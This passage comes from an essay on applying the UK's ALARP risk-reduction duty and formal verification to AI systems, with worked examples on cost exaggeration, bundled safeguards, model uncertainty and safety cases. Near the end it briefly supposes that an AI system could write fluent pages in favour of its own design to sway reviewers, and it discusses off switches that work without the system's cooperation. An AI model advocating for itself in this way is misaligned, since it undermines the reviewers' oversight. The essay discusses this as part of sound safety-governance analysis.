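The company with four plant designs has an easier task. Moving from B to C costs £700,000 and removes £320,000 of harm, so under a factor of 3 the company must make the move if it costs no more than £960,000. If the company overstates the cost by 40%, to £980,000, it can keep B, which is five times as likely as C to have an accident.

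Lost production is an easy cost to exaggerate, and HSE gives oil fields as an example. Suppose a platform that produces £1 million of oil a day must stop for ten days while workers fit a safeguard (the figures are invented). The company might claim a cost of £10 million. But the oil is still underground, and the company can pump it at the end of the field's life. If that is five years away, then at HSE's 2003 discount rate of 3.5% the delay costs

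£10 million × (1 − 1.035⁻⁵) ≈ £1.6 million,

plus some extra running costs.

Regulators can ask for independent quotes, and a supplier's offer to do the job for less would quickly settle a dispute over the firm's cost estimate. If the firm provides no evidence for its estimate, the verifier could use the regulator's own lower figure. But some costs, such as the disruption caused by working around old pipes, are specific to one plant and have no market price, so someone with experience has to judge them.

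The verifier can still help by calculating how wrong each cost would have to be to change the decision. The sensor's price would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30, but an error of less than 40% in the price of design C would be enough, so an inspector with limited time should check design C's price first.

### Good safeguards in bad packages

A firm can also avoid a cheap safeguard by grouping it with an expensive one. In this invented example, the disproportion factor is 3.

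| Measure | Cost | Harm removed | Most the firm must spend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas alarm | £10,000 | £20,000 | £60,000 | Required |
| Reinforced control room | £200,000 | £10,000 | £30,000 | Refused |
| Both as one package | £210,000 | £30,000 | £90,000 | Refused |

The alarm by itself is worth twice what it costs, but a firm that submits only the package can refuse both measures.

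Inspectors could use the same effect in reverse. If the control room cost £50,000, it would still fail by itself, but the package would cost £60,000 and pass. In both cases, the formal rule gives the right answer as long as the list includes the alarm as a separate option.

HSE deals with one form of grouping by telling firms to consider risks location by location. Suppose a railway could remove £1 million of harm by improving 100 level crossings at £50,000 each. The total cost is £5 million, five times the benefit, so at a disproportion factor of 3 the railway would not have to do it. But if ten busy crossings account for £800,000 of the harm, improving only those would cost £500,000, which is less than the benefit, and the railway would have to do it.

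However, a verifier can't just test each measure separately. A gas detector and the valve it closes are useless without each other, so each would fail the test even if the pair would pass easily. Twenty safeguards need only 20 tests if their effects add up, but if they interact, the verifier may have to compare all of the roughly one million combinations, and somebody has to estimate how each one would behave.

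### Certificates that go out of date

When the price of the third sensor falls from £56 to £10, the heater with two sensors no longer complies. The old proof contains no mistake, but it uses the old price. ONR describes the duty as ongoing and expects operators to review their assessments periodically.

Formal methods are useful here because the check is easy to repeat. If a regulator published the sensor's new price, a program could recalculate the total for every certified heater overnight, whereas human inspectors would need years to reopen that many files.

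The calculation is different for a heater already in somebody's kitchen. The third sensor removes £6 of risk over a heater's whole life, so a factor of 3 requires the firm to spend up to £18 on it. The sensor costs £10, so a new heater must have one. Adding it to an old heater would also require an engineer's visit, at perhaps £80, and would remove less risk because the heater has fewer years left, so the firm could leave the old heaters as they are.

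A developer who finds a better safeguard for an AI system can often update every copy at little cost, without an engineer's visit, so the duty would require many more improvements after release than it does for heaters. An update may introduce new faults, so the developer would have to verify the new version before sending it out.

Somebody still has to decide how often to check. ONR accepts that reopening every decision can be wasteful. When a company builds a series of reactors to one design, ONR may let the previous plant serve as the template for the next without fresh ALARP arguments, if the overall risk is low and not too much time has passed. The company must still take account of anything it learned from building and running the earlier plant. An expiry date on each certificate would be a similar compromise.

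### Harms without an agreed price

The formula uses both a money value for risk, v, and a disproportion factor, g, but only their product affects the result. A value of £2 million per death with a factor of 3 selects the same designs as £6 million with a factor of 1.

This may partly settle an old dispute over the apparent conflict between ALARP and conventional cost-benefit analysis, which Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) set out to resolve in *ALARP*. In the formula, the conflict disappears if the extra weight is part of the value of safety, for instance because people particularly dread the accident. But somebody has to decide how much extra weight to give that dread.

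HSE already makes some such choices, such as counting a death from cancer double. It also believes that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one person each. A formula that adds up expected deaths treats the two cases alike. A developer could raise the number of deaths in each accident to the power of 1.2, so that ten deaths at once count as 10^1.2 ≈ 16, but no engineering principle determines the exponent.

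Other harms, such as wrongly rejecting a job applicant because of her sex, have no agreed monetary value. The EU's AI Act covers risks to fundamental rights like these as well as risks to safety. If the developer leaves the value blank, the program will treat the harm as costing nothing. The developer could instead give discrimination its own limit, such as a maximum difference between the error rates for men and women. That keeps the harm in the specification, but a cost-minimising program may then go right up to the limit.

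A verifier can at least reduce how much people need to agree on. For the four plant designs, it could prove that C is the right choice if society would spend anywhere between about £4.4 million and £77 million to prevent a death, including the disproportion factor. The company could then build C without first settling whether the figure should be £5 million or £50 million.

### A correct proof about the wrong model

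Suppose a verifier proves that an AI system has at most a 10⁻⁶ chance of causing a disaster. The proof is correct, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in some important way, and in that case the chance of disaster is 10⁻². The total is

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻⁴,

a hundred times the proved figure. About 99% of the risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

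Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

A risk assessment provides only P(X | A), the chance of a catastrophe X if the assessment's reasoning A holds. For example, a report might put a risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million.

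The chance that the report contains a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers aren't bad enough to retract. The problem is most obvious when the claimed risk is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no chain of human reasoning is that reliable.

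In general, a flawed argument can overestimate a risk as easily as underestimate it, but when the estimate is already close to zero, there is almost no room for the true risk to be lower. No verifier can prove the 1% and the 10⁻² in the example, which are guesses, but even crude guesses are enough to show which term is larger.

Ord and colleagues point out that an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. For example, an engineer might use Newton's theory of gravity to build a model of one asteroid's path and then calculate the chance that it will hit the Earth. Formal proof helps most with the calculations, where mistakes are common. Audits have found errors in about 88% of working spreadsheets, and a search routine in the standard Java libraries had a bug that nobody noticed for nine years.

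Suppose the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, and the model and the calculations 99% each. The probability that the argument is sound is then 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 97.9%. Perfect calculations would raise that to 98.9%, roughly halving the chance of a flaw, but further work on the proof could not make the argument any more reliable.

### Where to spend the next pound on safety

A duty to keep reducing risk could therefore lead a developer to spend money on the wrong improvements. The table shows the effect of three improvements to the system with a proved bound of 10⁻⁶.

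| Improvement | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Prove a bound of 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Halve the chance that the model is wrong | 0.51 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Make a wrong model ten times less dangerous | 0.11 × 10⁻⁴ |

Making the proved bound a thousand times stricter removes only about 1% of the risk. Once the bound is well below the risk from a wrong model, lowering it further barely reduces the total risk.

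The cost test goes wrong in the same way if R in the formula is only the risk inside the model. Suppose the disaster would do £1 billion of harm. Tightening the bound from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ would then be worth about £1,000. An emergency cut-off that made a wrong model ten times less dangerous would be worth £90,000, but the verifier would give it no credit, because the model leaves out the risk it reduces. A firm could then refuse the cut-off however little it cost. R should include the risk that the model is wrong, even though that part has to be a guess.

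A second argument can reduce the guesswork. If a different team reaches the same bound by a different route, and each argument independently has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the bound holds whenever either argument is sound, the total is no more than 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁶. This reduction depends on independence, and teams that learned their models from the same data would share many mistakes.

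The other response is to set structural rules, like aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures. Where an accident could kill many people, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operating practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. For an AI system, a developer might require that no single component can trigger an irreversible action, or that the off switch works without the system's cooperation. A verifier checking such rules still needs an accurate description of how the parts connect, but that is easier to get right than a failure rate.

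HSE wrote its guidance on these points between 2001 and 2003. HSE (2025) said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework.

### A safety case around the proof

Britain's nuclear operators present their ALARP arguments in the safety case their licences require, the same kind of document as the Nimrod's. No law requires a separate ALARP document, but ONR wants the evidence in writing, and a court would ask for it too.

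An AI developer could put its proof in a document of the same kind. Suppose a company wants an AI system to balance an electricity grid. Its safety case would include the proof that the chance of a blackout is below the limit, and tests of the world model against data from past winters. It would also list the other safeguards the company considered, such as requiring a person to approve large changes, with the cost and benefit of each one it rejected. The verifier would check the calculations, and people would judge the tests and the decisions to reject safeguards.

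This loses an advantage of formal proof, that anyone can check it with a small program. Reviewers of a safety case have to understand the subject, and they can't read everything, so ONR's inspectors sample the parts that matter most for the risk.

The Nimrod inquiry showed that a safety case can also merely record what everyone already believes. An AI system could make this problem worse by writing hundreds of fluent pages in favour of its own design. The independent search for options is probably the best protection, because a reviewer who has a list of rejected or missing safeguards can ask about each one. Reviewers also need the power to refuse and enough time to use it.

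| Part of the duty | What a verifier can prove | What analysts can estimate | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | The modelled risk is below the limit | How likely the model is to be wrong, and how dangerous that would be | How low the limit should be |
| Options | No safer design on the list passes the cost test | How many designs the search missed | Whether the search was thorough enough |
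| Costs | The sums are right, and by how much a cost must change to alter the result | Prices and lost production | Which costs are fair to count |
| Grouping | No listed combination has a lower total | How safeguards affect one another | Whether an alternative would leave the firm in the same business |
| Time | The certified design still has a lower total than a newly published one | How quickly safeguards are getting cheaper | How often to check again |
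| Values | One design is best across a whole range of values | What people would pay for more safety | The disproportion factor, and the weight of harms without a price |
| Single failures | No listed fault causes a catastrophe alone | Which faults might share a cause | Which faults are too far-fetched to list |
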